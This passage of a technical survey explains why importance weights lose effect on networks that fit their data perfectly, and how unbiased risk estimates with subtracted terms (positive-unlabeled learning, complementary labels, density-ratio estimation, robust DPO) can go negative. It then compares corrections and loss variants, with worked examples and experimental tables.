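Xu and colleagues argue that weights can still help by making margins grow faster. Their bound on a network's error under the target distribution has two main terms. The first is the importance-weighted share of training examples whose margin is below a threshold. The second shrinks as the threshold rises and grows with the mismatch between the training and target distributions. Once a network separates the data, setting the threshold at its smallest margin makes the first term zero. The training weights then affect the bound only through that margin. This favours weights that emphasize examples near the decision boundary, which need not be those more common in the target distribution.

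Wang and colleagues instead blame the loss function. When the loss has an exponential tail, multiplying it by a weight is equivalent to shifting the margin by a constant, which becomes negligible as margins grow. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of the margin. If the loss in the spam example falls as $1/m$, the ratio of $a$ to $b$ settles at the cube root of 100, about 4.6, and the message with one prize and two meetings is permanently classified as spam.

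The cube root is also a reason the usual importance weights may be too small for this loss. In a simplified linear problem where one class is $\tau$ times as common as the other, Wang and colleagues proved that weights of about $\tau^3$ on the rare class work well. In the same problem under severe imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth, while the new method's error can approach zero. Using $\tau^3$ instead of $\tau$ makes the weighted loss a biased estimate of the target loss.

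The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten times as many cats as dogs, and on a 2% sample of CelebA. The table shows accuracy on balanced test data, averaged over ten runs. "Larger weights" are the importance weights raised to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA.

| Training | CIFAR-10, logistic loss | CIFAR-10, slower-falling loss | CelebA, logistic loss | CelebA, slower-falling loss |
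|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Importance weights | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Larger weights | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Importance weights, early stopping | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Larger weights, early stopping | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

In the first three rows, where the networks fitted every example, larger weights helped only with the new loss. Early stopping with the ordinary loss did about as well or better, but the comparison includes no unweighted networks with early stopping, so it doesn't separate the effect of early stopping from that of the weights. Removing data again did best for the worst group in CelebA, with an accuracy of 72.1% (standard error 8.6 points), compared with 53.3% for a tuned version of the new loss and 43.1% for ordinary weighting.

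Zhai and colleagues extended the negative result to weights that change during training, including methods that keep increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. For very wide networks with squared loss, they proved that any such method produces a model close to the one from ordinary training if the weights settle at positive values. L2 regularization makes a substantial difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues agree with Wang and colleagues that a different classification loss can restore the weights' effect.

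Zhai and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited training time and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. Real networks may satisfy neither condition. But Zhai and colleagues also cite tests on real applications in which reweighting did not significantly improve on ordinary training, even with early stopping.

### When weights still change the model

Recent work has focused on training that stops before a perfect fit. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it improved on all four together and could tell them apart by about step 70. In their simplified model, weighting changes the order of learning but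 not the final result.

Weights can also have a lasting effect when a model is too small to fit all its data. A common case is retraining only the last layer of a large network. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the weight that equalizes the error rates of two classes, assuming normally distributed features and squared loss. If the rare class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data and there are $\delta$ features per example, the weight on that class should be

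$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class frequencies. With $\pi=0.2$ and one feature for every five examples ($\delta=0.2$), that ratio is 4, but the full formula gives a weight of 7. The required weight grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches $2\pi$, and no weight equalizes the errors once $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$. When $\delta$ is below $2\pi$, weighting gives a lower error than removing data, the reverse of Sagawa and colleagues' result for large networks. In an example with moderately well-separated classes, the formulas give an error of 5.5% for weighting and 9.1% for removing data.

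Large language models often see most of their pretraining data only once or a few times, and they do not predict every token with certainty, so the argument from zero loss doesn't apply to them. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, one eighth of them mathematics and the rest general knowledge. Doubling the weight on the mathematics loss, with the same data, raised the score on school mathematics problems from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on a broad knowledge test also rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.3%.

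Li and colleagues chose these weights to improve the model's abilities and not to match a target distribution, so they were not importance weights. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to a separate effective learning rate for each subject. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), which examines how models learn from examples in a prompt, provides a closer test of importance weighting. Weighting the pretraining tasks by a ratio of probability densities made almost no difference for one family of task distributions and brought a small improvement for another when the mismatch was large.

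Later stages of training can use small datasets and many epochs, for example when a developer trains a reward model on weighted comparisons. These conditions are closer to those in Byrd and Lipton's experiment with BERT, so the effect of the weights may depend on when training stops.

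## Loss estimates that can fall below zero

Importance weights are never negative, but some unbiased estimates subtract losses as well as adding them. This in effect gives some examples a negative weight, so a network can lower its estimated loss by making the loss on those examples as large as possible.

### Learning without negative examples

Suppose a bank wants to detect fraudulent payments. Its investigators have confirmed 100 frauds, but nobody has confirmed that any payment is honest. The bank also has 10,000 unchecked payments and knows that 20% of all payments are fraudulent. Researchers call this problem positive-unlabeled learning. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) starts from a 2015 unbiased estimator for this problem.

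Let $\pi$ be the share of positives, which here are frauds. Write $R_p^+$ for the average loss on positives when "positive" counts as the right answer, and $R_p^-$ for the average loss on the same cases when "negative" does. Likewise, $R_n^-$ and $R_u^-$ are the average losses on negatives and on unlabeled cases when "negative" counts as right. The true risk is

$$R=\pi R_p^+ +(1-\pi)R_n^-.$$

The bank has no confirmed negatives from which to estimate $R_n^-$. But the unlabeled payments are a mixture of frauds and honest payments, so $R_u^-=\pi R_p^-+(1-\pi)R_n^-$. Solving for the missing term gives $(1-\pi)R_n^-=R_u^--\pi R_p^-$. Replacing each risk with an average over the data gives the estimator:

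$$\hat R=\pi\hat R_p^+ +\hat R_u^- -\pi\hat R_p^-.$$

The unlabeled payments stand in for honest ones, and the subtracted term removes the frauds hidden among them.

Suppose each mistake has a loss of 1, and a classifier flags 90% of frauds and 5% of honest payments. Its true risk is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. On average it flags 22% of the unlabeled payments and 90% of the confirmed frauds, so the estimate averages 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.22 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.06, which equals the true risk.

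### How the estimate becomes negative

The true difference $R_u^--\pi R_p^-$ cannot be negative, because it equals $(1-\pi)R_n^-$, and losses are never negative. But the two terms are estimated from different payments, which a flexible network can treat differently. If it flags the 100 confirmed frauds and nothing else, its estimated risk is 0 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. This is lower than the good classifier's estimated risk, even though the network's true risk is about 0.2 because it misses almost every new fraud.

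An unbounded loss makes the problem worse. With the logistic loss, a network that gives a score of $s$ to the confirmed frauds and $-s$ to the unlabeled payments has an estimated risk of $-0.2s+\ln(1+e^{-s})$. This is about −2 when $s$ is 10 and −200 when $s$ is 1,000, so training can keep lowering it without limit. Adding the confirmed frauds to the unlabeled set would barely help, because each confirmed fraud has a subtracted weight of 0.2/100 = 0.002, while its copy among the unlabeled payments would have an added weight of only about 0.0001.

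In 2017, Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Even digits were the positive class, and the training data were 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. For comparison, they trained the same models on 100 even and 50 odd digits, all labeled. With a linear model, the unbiased estimator gave a lower test risk than training on the small labeled set.

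The experiment then used a network with 100 hidden units and about 78,600 parameters. Its training risk kept falling and went below zero. Its test risk was at first lower than that of the network trained on labeled digits but ended higher. The loss in this experiment always lay between 0 and 1, so the training risk could not fall below about −0.5. Training on an estimate can therefore go wrong even when the estimate has a lower bound.

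### Labels that name a wrong class

A similar subtraction appears in learning from complementary labels, each of which names a class that an example does not belong to. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to collect such labels. It is easier for an annotator to say that a photograph does not show a truck than to choose the right class from a long list. And a survey on a very private question could store an answer that does not apply to the respondent instead of the one that does.

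Let there be $K$ classes, and let $\ell(j)$ be the loss if class $j$ were the right answer. If the complementary label $\bar y$ is equally likely to be any of the wrong classes, an unbiased estimate of the true loss is

$$\bar\ell(\bar y)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell(j)-(K-1)\,\ell(\bar y).$$

Averaging over the $K-1$ possible labels subtracts the loss for each wrong class exactly once, which leaves only the loss for the right class.

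Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled only "not a truck", and there are ten possible classes. If a network gives every class a probability of 10%, its estimated loss is 2.3, which equals its true loss. If the network lowers the probability of "truck" to one in a million and divides the rest equally among the other classes, its true loss falls only to 2.2, but its estimated loss falls to about −91. With any of the other eight possible labels, the estimate would have been about 13.8. The nine possible estimates average 2.2, as unbiasedness requires, but the network trains on only one of them.

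### Fixed and redrawn labels

Chou and colleagues used complementary labels to isolate the cause of the negative risk. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either the true labels, one fixed complementary label per image, or a new complementary label drawn for every image in each epoch. The networks with fixed and redrawn labels minimized the same formula for 300 epochs.

The estimated risk became strongly negative with fixed labels, but when the labels were redrawn it fluctuated without staying negative. In the cat example, the score of a network that has learned to rule out "truck" rises from −91 to 13.8 when the label changes to "not a ship". The experiment identifies the cause, but redrawing the labels is not a remedy because it requires knowing the true ones.

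Chou and colleagues explain the result through the gradient. They prove that the gradient of the unbiased estimate is also unbiased, meaning its average over all possible complementary labels equals the gradient from the true label. They then measured these gradients during training runs that used true labels, so errors could not accumulate. The averaged gradient pointed in the right direction, but the gradient from a single complementary label often pointed somewhere very different.

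They conclude that the fixed label is the root cause of the overfitting and that the high variance of the gradient is the direct cause. Variance alone cannot explain the difference, because redrawn labels give equally noisy gradients for any given network. But the errors from redrawn labels partly cancel over many epochs, while a fixed label pushes the network in the same direction each time.

### Correcting the negative part

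Let $\hat r$ be the estimate of the part of the risk that cannot truly be negative. For the bank, this is $\hat r=\hat R_u^--\pi\hat R_p^-$. The non-negative correction of Kiryo and colleagues replaces it with zero whenever it is negative:

$$\tilde R=\pi\hat R_p^+ +\max(0,\hat r).$$

With the correction, the network that memorized the confirmed frauds has an estimated loss of 0 instead of −0.2. Making its scores more extreme no longer lowers the estimate, but 0 is still the lowest possible value and is lower than the good classifier's 0.06, so the correction doesn't rule out memorization.

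For this reason, Kiryo and colleagues also reverse some gradient steps. Their algorithm computes $\hat r$ on each minibatch and, if the result is below a chosen tolerance, takes a step that raises $\hat r$ instead of one that lowers the estimated risk. In the bank example, this step makes the network less certain about the confirmed frauds and more likely to flag unlabeled payments.

Another option, the absolute-value correction, replaces $\hat r$ with $|\hat r|$. The memorizing network then scores 0.2, worse than the good classifier. But a network that flags the confirmed frauds and an arbitrary 20% of the unlabeled payments has $\hat r=0$ and again scores 0. The correction makes the network flag the right number of payments, but which payments it flags depends on how it generalizes.

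Shu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, use a more general penalty. They study classifiers that must recognize new classes missing from the labeled data, and they minimize

$$\hat R+\lambda\max(0,-\hat r)^t.$$

With $t=1$, setting $\lambda=1$ gives the non-negative correction and $\lambda=2$ gives the absolute value. If the loss is unbounded, the penalty guarantees a lower bound only if $t$ is greater than 1, or if $t=1$ and $\lambda$ is at least 1. Otherwise, the penalty grows too slowly to offset the negative estimate.

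### The bias of each correction

The non-negative correction never lowers the estimate, so it overestimates a fixed model's risk by $\mathbb E[\max(0,-\hat r)]$ on average. The absolute value doubles this bias, and the general penalty has a bias of $\lambda\,\mathbb E[\max(0,-\hat r)^t]$. Shu and colleagues chose a penalty to keep the original unbiased estimate unchanged, but their full objective is still biased because the penalty is never negative. Reversed gradient steps do not correspond to one fixed estimate of the risk, so they have no comparable bias.

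Kiryo and colleagues prove that the bias of the non-negative correction is positive whenever $\hat r$ has some chance of being negative, and that it shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. Let $\rho=(1-\pi)R_n^-$ be the true value that $\hat r$ estimates, and let $C$ be the largest possible loss. Replacing one of the $n_p$ labeled positives changes $\hat r$ by at most $\pi C/n_p$, and replacing one of the $n_u$ unlabeled examples changes it by at most $C/n_u$. Because no single example has much influence, a standard inequality limits the chance that $\hat r$ falls from $\rho$ to below zero:

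$$\Pr(\hat r<0)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2\rho^2/C^2}{\pi^2/n_p+1/n_u}\right).$$

When $\hat r$ is negative, the correction adds at most $\pi C$, so the bias is at most $\pi C$ times this probability.

For the bank's good classifier, $\rho$ is 0.04, and the bias is at most about 0.0003. With twice as much data, this upper limit falls below one in a million. If a better classifier flagged only 1.25% of honest payments, $\rho$ would be 0.01 and the limit would be 0.13, too high to be useful.

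These limits apply to a model chosen in advance. As with IPS, the corresponding guarantee for a trained network can be useless if the network can memorize its training data.

Some additional bias can even help training. Kiryo and colleagues tested their algorithm with values of $\pi$ up to 20% too low or too high. On three of four datasets, a value 10% or 20% too high worked at least as well as the correct one, while values that were too low did more harm. A larger $\pi$ increases the subtracted term, so the correction takes effect sooner.

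### How well the corrections work

In the main tests by Kiryo and colleagues, with 1,000 labeled positives, deep networks trained on the unbiased estimate overfitted on all four datasets. The corrected method fixed this, but it combined the non-negative correction with full-size reversed steps, so the tests do not separate the two effects. Ishida and colleagues separated the two effects for complementary labels. For flexible networks, the non-negative correction alone beat the unbiased estimate, and reversed steps did best for most of training. The methods performed similarly with linear models.

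Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, consider a learner that has two sets of unlabeled examples and knows only the share of positives in each. The unbiased estimate subtracts two terms, and their coefficients grow as the shares become more similar. If half the test examples are positive, each coefficient is about 0.17 for shares of 80% and 20%, but 1 for shares of 60% and 40%.

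The table shows their results for a five-layer network that separates even from odd MNIST digits, with shares of 60% and 40%. The "leaky" correction multiplies a negative $\hat r$ by an adjustable negative number, and the absolute value is the special case where that number is −1. The final column is the average final accuracy plus the average drop in accuracy after the best epoch.

| Training objective | Final test accuracy | Best test accuracy during training |
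|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 53.3% | 91.1% |
| Absolute value | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Non-negative | 88.1% | 91.5% |
| Leaky | 90.3% | 91.5% |

At its best epoch, the network trained on the unbiased estimate was nearly as accurate as the others. The corrections mainly kept later training from undoing what the network had learned. A linear model trained on the unbiased estimate finished with 87.2% accuracy, far better than the deep network. Lu and colleagues found that overfitting usually began around the time the estimated risk became negative, but they only conjecture a causal link. General methods for reducing overfitting, such as dropout and penalties on large parameters, did not solve the problem.

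Recent work still uses such corrections. In *A Unified Empirical Risk Minimization Framework for Flexible N-Tuples Weak Supervision*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) study learning from groups of examples when the learner knows only something about each group as a whole, such as that all its examples belong to the same class or that at least one is positive. They express each kind of data as a mixture of positives and negatives, then solve for the two original distributions. This generally requires subtraction, so they add correction functions to handle the resulting negative terms. The same algebra can correct for wrong labels in human preference data.

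### Replacing the loss

Chou and colleagues avoid the subtraction by changing the order of two steps. The usual method first replaces the error rate with a smooth loss that a network can minimize, and then rewrites that loss for complementary labels. They rewrite the error rate first. When a classifier is wrong, it has a one in $K-1$ chance of choosing the class that the complementary label rules out. The error rate is therefore

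$$\Pr(\text{wrong})=(K-1)\Pr(\text{prediction}=\bar y).$$

The estimate from this formula is unbiased and cannot be negative on any dataset, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a network cannot train on it directly. Chou and colleagues tested smooth replacements, including $-\ln(1-p_{\bar y})$, where $p_{\bar y}$ is the probability the network gives the ruled-out class. In the cat example, when the network lowers its probability for "truck" to almost zero, this loss falls from 0.105 to almost zero, while the unbiased cross-entropy estimate falls from 2.3 to −91.

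The new loss is a biased estimate of the original smooth loss, but the mean squared error of its gradient was roughly two orders of magnitude lower. It also led to better classifiers:

| Data and network | Unbiased | Non-negative | Reversed steps | Replacement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 80.1% | 86.7% | 90.9% | 94.7% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters), one hidden layer | 54.3% | 56.8% | 65.7% | 76.4% |
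| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 10.9% | 30.8% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 29.1% | 33.8% | 41.1% | 53.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet trained on the unbiased estimate did barely better than the 10% accuracy expected from random guessing. Changing the order of the steps would not help the bank, because its estimate can be negative even when every mistake has a loss of exactly 1.

### Keeping the unbiased estimate for validation

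The unbiased estimate remains useful on held-out data, especially when nobody has true labels for validation. Ishida and colleagues trained networks with two older methods and chose the settings and the stopping epoch with either the method's own objective or the unbiased estimate. In eight comparisons, the unbiased estimate led to higher test accuracy in four, equal accuracy in one, slightly lower accuracy in one and clearly lower accuracy in two (73.5% instead of 77.5%, and 25.9% instead of 33.4%).

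Complementary labels also make validation noisier. If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time on a ten-class problem, an estimate of its error rate from 6,000 held-out images has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points with complementary labels, compared with 0.4 points with true labels. The extra noise worsens the optimizer's curse when someone uses these estimates to pick the best of many epochs.

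### Train-loss hacking in density-ratio estimation

Importance weights themselves can come from an estimate that subtracts terms. If nobody recorded the probabilities behind a dataset, an analyst can train a network to estimate the ratio $r^*(x)=p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ between the target density $p_t$ and the source density $p_s$, using a sample from each. One common objective comes from the squared error of the estimated ratio $r$, averaged over the source distribution:

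$$\tfrac12\mathbb E_s\big[(r-r^*)^2\big]=\tfrac12\mathbb E_s[r^2]-\mathbb E_t[r]+\text{constant}.$$

The middle term follows because $r^*$ is the importance weight, and training can omit the constant.

This objective has a finite minimum at $r=r^*$ when it is computed with the true averages. But a flexible network trained on two finite samples can output a huge ratio at every target point and zero at every source point, which drives the objective toward minus infinity. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (Kato and Teshima, 2021) calls this "train-loss hacking". The resulting importance weights are useless because they are zero on the source data the analyst wants to reweight. The average ratio on source data should be 1, so the average-weight check can also reveal this failure.

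Limiting the network's output to some maximum $B$ does not solve the problem. The network can output $B$ on the target sample and zero on the source sample, which gives an objective of $-B$. Kato and Teshima instead assume that the true ratio is always below $B$. Then $p_s-p_t/B$ is never negative, so neither is $\mathbb E_s[r^2]-\mathbb E_t[r^2]/B$. They apply the non-negative correction to this part:

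$$-\hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[r-\frac{r^2}{2B}\Big]+\max\Big(0,\;\tfrac12\hat{\mathbb E}_s[r^2]-\tfrac1{2B}\hat{\mathbb E}_t[r^2]\Big).$$

This objective cannot fall below $-B/2$, but as in the bank example, a network that separates the two samples can still reach that bound. Kato and Teshima recommend reversed gradient steps in practice, although they got similar results without them. For a fixed model, the bias again shrinks exponentially as the samples grow.

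The method was tested on 1,000 points from each of two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in a single dimension. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated ratio for several values of $B$.

| Dimensions | Uncorrected network | Corrected, $B=2$ | Corrected, $B=5$ | Corrected, $B=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 2.69 | 1.31 | 1.44 | 3.10 |
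| 50 | 8.72 | 1.61 | 2.61 | 8.80 |
| 100 | 4.85 | 1.63 | 2.71 | 11.56 |

The correction helped greatly when $B$ was low, but with $B=20$ it did worse than no correction in 20 dimensions or more. The true ratio in this test has no upper limit, so every choice of $B$ violates the method's assumption. Predicting a ratio of 1 everywhere, which gives every point the same weight, would have a mean squared error of about 1.72 over the source distribution. In 50 or 100 dimensions, even the best corrected network did only slightly better than that.

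The correction was more useful for detecting images from unfamiliar classes. When airplanes were the familiar class in CIFAR-10, it raised the chance of ranking an airplane above a non-airplane image from 74.5% to 93.4%.

Another option is a loss with a floor, such as the one Kitazawa (2024) proposes in *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation*, which made training more stable. However, Kato and Teshima point out that a floor alone does not prevent train-loss hacking, because a network may approach the floor by making the ratio ever larger on the target sample. Kitazawa also found no significant gain in accuracy over a KL-divergence loss with no floor. With both losses, the errors grew sharply as the KL divergence between the two distributions increased.

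## Debiased losses for wrong preference labels and faulty verifiers

People who compare a language model's responses sometimes pick the worse one, and programs that check its answers sometimes accept wrong ones. Developers who know the error rates can make these errors cancel on average, using the same kind of algebra that let the bank do without confirmed honest payments. The resulting loss again includes a subtracted term that a flexible model can exploit.

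A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs without first training a separate model to predict rewards. Let $\pi$ be the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model, $y_w$ the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the other one. DPO computes the margin

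$$m=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

and minimizes $\ell(m)=\ln(1+e^{-m})$, so training increases $m$. The constant $\beta$ determines how far the model has to move for a given margin. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ by about 22,000.

### Robust DPO

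Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses a known share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, where $\varepsilon$ is less than one half. They look for a loss $\hat\ell$ that equals the DPO loss on average. Take a pair whose margin is $m$ under the right label. If the recorded label is right, training computes $\hat\ell(m)$. If it is wrong, the responses swap places and training computes $\hat\ell(-m)$. Unbiasedness therefore requires

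$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-m)=\ell(m).$$

The same equation must hold with $-m$ in place of $m$. Solving the two together, and using $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$, gives

$$\hat\ell(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

The robust loss is the ordinary loss minus a multiple of the margin, so it has no lower bound. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, it is about −3.3 at a margin of 10, −33 at a margin of 100, and 13.3 at a margin of −10. If the model orders a pair correctly with a margin of 10, the average over possible labels is 0.8 × (−3.33) + 0.2 × 13.33, which is practically zero, as it should be. But the dataset contains only one label for the pair, and a network that memorizes that label with a margin of 10 gets −3.3 whether the label is right or wrong.

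The slope of the DPO loss approaches zero as the margin grows, so training gradually stops increasing the margin on a pair the model has learned. The slope of the robust loss approaches $-\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ instead, which is $-1/3$ for $\varepsilon=0.2$, so training keeps increasing the margin even after the model has memorized the pair.

A network can lower its estimated loss without limit even if it doesn't memorize every label. If it gives all pairs margins of the same size and disagrees with a share $f$ of the recorded labels, the average loss at large margins has a slope of $(f-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is negative whenever $f$ is below $\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 20% but chance reversed only 19% of the labels, the estimated loss of a model that orders every pair correctly keeps falling as its margins grow. The loss of a model that memorizes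 all the labels falls 20 times faster.

Collecting more labels for each pair helps only partly. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and ten independent labels per pair, about 38% of the pairs have at most one wrong label, and the loss on those pairs is still unbounded below. The estimate also becomes noisier as the margin grows. For a single label at the same $\varepsilon$, its standard deviation is two thirds of the margin, so training moves toward the region where the estimate is least reliable.

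The robustness also comes from the straight line. Random reversals only multiply the average of a loss of $-m$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, which weakens the loss without changing its direction. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, the slope of the robust loss always lies between −3 and −2, so the loss is nearly a straight line.

### What the guarantees assume

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a convergence rate for a simple class of policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, provided the starting model produces sufficiently varied responses. The error in the learned parameters shrinks at a rate of $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of pairs. Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 25 times as many at $\varepsilon=0.4$.

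The proof assumes that the policy's parameters and outputs stay within fixed limits, so the margin cannot grow indefinitely. Allowing margins of up to 10 instead of 1 makes the main term of the error bound over 4,000 times larger. For neural networks, the bound stays above zero even with unlimited data.

### Losses with a floor

A more cautious method is label smoothing, known here as conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. It adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it:

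$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+\varepsilon m.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, this loss has its minimum at a margin of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, so training reduces any larger margin. However, the loss is biased. If the model orders a pair correctly with a margin of 10, the smoothed loss averages 3.2 over possible labels, while the clean DPO loss is almost zero. A network can still memorize wrong labels, but smoothing limits how confidently it does so.

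The plain DPO loss has a floor at zero but no finite optimum for a single label, so training also keeps increasing the margin, though ever more slowly. IPO, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues write it as $(m-\tfrac12)^2$, so training stops at a margin of one half. A robust version of IPO would still have a floor. Because $(-m-\tfrac12)^2=(m-\tfrac12)^2+2m$, the correction would subtract a multiple of $m$ from the squared loss, which only moves the minimum, to a margin of about 0.83 when $\varepsilon=0.2$. Whether a corrected loss has a floor therefore depends on the original loss as well as on the correction.

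### How robust DPO performed

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier defined the true reward, and they reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model first, the same correction raised the final policy's mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

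Robust DPO's score did not fall between steps 200 and 1,000, so this experiment shows no collapse. But it was a mild test of memorization, because with 16 pairs per step and 10,000 training pairs, the model saw each pair less than twice on average.

A second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data, in which the true share of wrong labels is unknown. Of four values assumed for this share, 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

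### Correcting the predicted probability

A different method puts the correction inside the logarithm. DPO's predicted probability that people prefer $y_w$ is $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. After random reversals, the probability of the recorded label is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\sigma(-m)$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, fit this second probability to the data. Apart from a constant, their "unbiased DPO" (UDPO) loss is

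$$-\ln\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

They use the same formula to train reward models.

"Unbiased" here describes the optimum. With the right $\varepsilon$ and unlimited data, the best margin is the same as with clean labels, but the loss does not equal the DPO loss on average. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss, apart from the constant, and rejected it for that reason.

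The table compares the four losses at $\varepsilon=0.2$. "Push" means how fast the loss falls as the margin rises, so training reduces the margin when the push is negative.

| Loss | Value at $m=10$ | Lowest value | Push at $m=-5$ | Push at $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.00005 | 0, as $m$ grows without limit | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| Label smoothing | 2.0 | 0.50, at $m=1.39$ | 0.79 | −0.20 |
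| Robust DPO | −3.3 | none | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| UDPO | 0.00003 | 0, as $m$ grows without limit | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

UDPO avoids robust DPO's weakness because its loss is bounded below and its gradient shrinks as the network grows more confident. But memorizing the recorded labels still gives the lowest loss. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a network that confidently fits every recorded label has a loss close to 0, while one that confidently orders every pair correctly has a loss of about 0.28.

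UDPO changes how strongly training pulls the network toward memorization. Suppose the network has learned a general pattern that contradicts a wrong label, giving the recorded pair a margin of −5. UDPO's gradient on that pair is about 50 times smaller than DPO's. The gradient is reduced just as much for correctly labeled pairs that the model misorders by the same margin.

Developers rarely know the true value of $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues prove that setting it too high does not harm the optimum, but their proof assumes that the true preference is always certain. If 70% of people prefer one response and a developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.4, the formula cannot predict that more than 60% of recorded labels favor that response. Training then raises the margin without limit, as if everyone preferred it.

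They tested the losses on dialogue and summarization data and tuned each method's settings. GPT-5 compared the responses with the starting model's. The table shows win rates for Llama-3.2-3B, with the original labels and with another 40% reversed.

| Method | Dialogue, original | Dialogue, 40% reversed | Summaries, original | Summaries, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
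| Label smoothing | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

Robust DPO nearly matched UDPO and did much better than DPO, again with no sign of collapse. Dr. DPO, another noise-resistant method, did best on summaries with 40% reversals, at 82.9%. UDPO's advantage over robust DPO was larger with Qwen-3-1.7B, where UDPO's average win rate was 79.4% and robust DPO's was 74.5%.

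The unbiased correction was less dependable for reward models. On a broader dataset, it lowered the win rate from 68.9% to 63.6% with Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 54.3% to 63.9% with Qwen-3-8B. The UDPO formula gave win rates of 72.5% with Llama and 64.6% with Qwen.

### Combining human and machine labels

Machine labels cost less than human ones, but their errors usually follow patterns. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, correct for them without assuming random reversals. They work with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, and a version of DPO adapted to them. A machine labels all $n$ pairs, and people label a random subset of $n_h$. The training objective is

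$$\frac1n\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell_{\text{machine}}+\frac1{n_h}\sum_{\text{human-labeled}}\left(\ell_{\text{human}}-\ell_{\text{machine}}\right),$$

where the subscripts show which label each loss uses. The structure is that of the doubly robust estimator. For a fixed model, the second sum cancels the machine's errors on average, however bad the machine is.

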